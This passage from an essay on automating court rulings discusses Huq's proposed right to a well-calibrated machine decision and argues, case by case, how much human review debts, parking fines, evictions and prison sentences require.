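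He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would require. Under this right, Catherine Taylor's complaint would be that the state used a bad system, not that it got her case wrong.

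This would give system-level oversight legal force, which it often lacks. A defendant could demand the error rates and challenge a program that misreads handwritten receipts. But if the program is well calibrated and still orders the plumber's customer to pay 300 euros too much, she has no claim under this right. Huq accepts that, because every system makes mistakes and even criminal courts convict without certain proof. Yet criminal courts also let the convicted person appeal, and tolerating unknown errors does not justify refusing to examine one that somebody points out.

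The two rights are compatible, so the customer could have both a decent program and a judge who looks at her receipt. A court can measure whether its reviewers add errors, and improve their working conditions if they do.

Huq also limits his argument more than his title suggests. He thought machine decisions suitable for high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, but unsuitable for questions with a moral element, which he found in many civil and criminal cases. He did not expect machines to become suitable for such questions soon. Language models have since made this limit harder to defend. If it no longer holds, his reasoning would extend to trials he excluded for technical reasons, and the case against automating them would depend much more on the arguments about mercy and blame.

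### A debt, a parking fine, an eviction and a prison sentence

An undisputed debt is the easiest case for a machine ruling. A statute can authorize the ruling, there is no conflicting evidence to weigh, and a court can usually return money taken by mistake. But it is hard to know whether a debt is undisputed. No judge is needed if the debtor has read the notice and agrees that she owes the money, but her silence may only mean that she never received it. Supervisors who check delivery and watch for creditors with unusual claims, together with a judge who is easy to reach, can answer most of the objections to automating these rulings. If the debtor objects that she already paid in cash, the court has to decide whether to believe her, and she should be able to insist that a person makes that decision.

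A parking fine is a mild accusation. The rule is usually precise, a photograph often settles the facts, and the driver knows better than any reviewer whether there was an emergency. A free and simple way to reach a human seems enough, if supervisors also test the cameras and look for streets where the signs mislead everybody. But if people can lose their car or their liberty over unpaid fines, a person should examine the case before the state takes that step, even if nobody reviewed the original fine.

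Software can calculate the arrears in an eviction case as easily as in a debt case, but a refund doesn't give a family its home back once someone else has moved in. The law may also let a court give the tenant more time, which calls for judgment about her circumstances. A tenant in serious difficulty may not answer letters, so a right to request human review doesn't protect her enough. A person with the power to refuse the eviction should examine every case before the order takes effect, and should try to contact a tenant who hasn't replied, since the landlord's file may contain nothing about her. Huq notes that automation makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, and that requiring a human adds friction, which may or may not be desirable. Some friction seems justified for evictions.

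Nearly all the objections apply to a prison sentence. The state blames someone for a past act, takes years that it can't return, and usually has to consider what kind of person the defendant is and whether to be lenient. The defendant should hear the reasons from someone who means them and who could have decided otherwise. Auditing can't provide that, and neither can a judge who gets involved only if the defendant asks. A judge should weigh every case, ideally settling on a sentence before seeing the software's recommendation. The drawback is that some defendants will get a harsh or careless judge and receive a longer sentence than a well-tested program would have given them.
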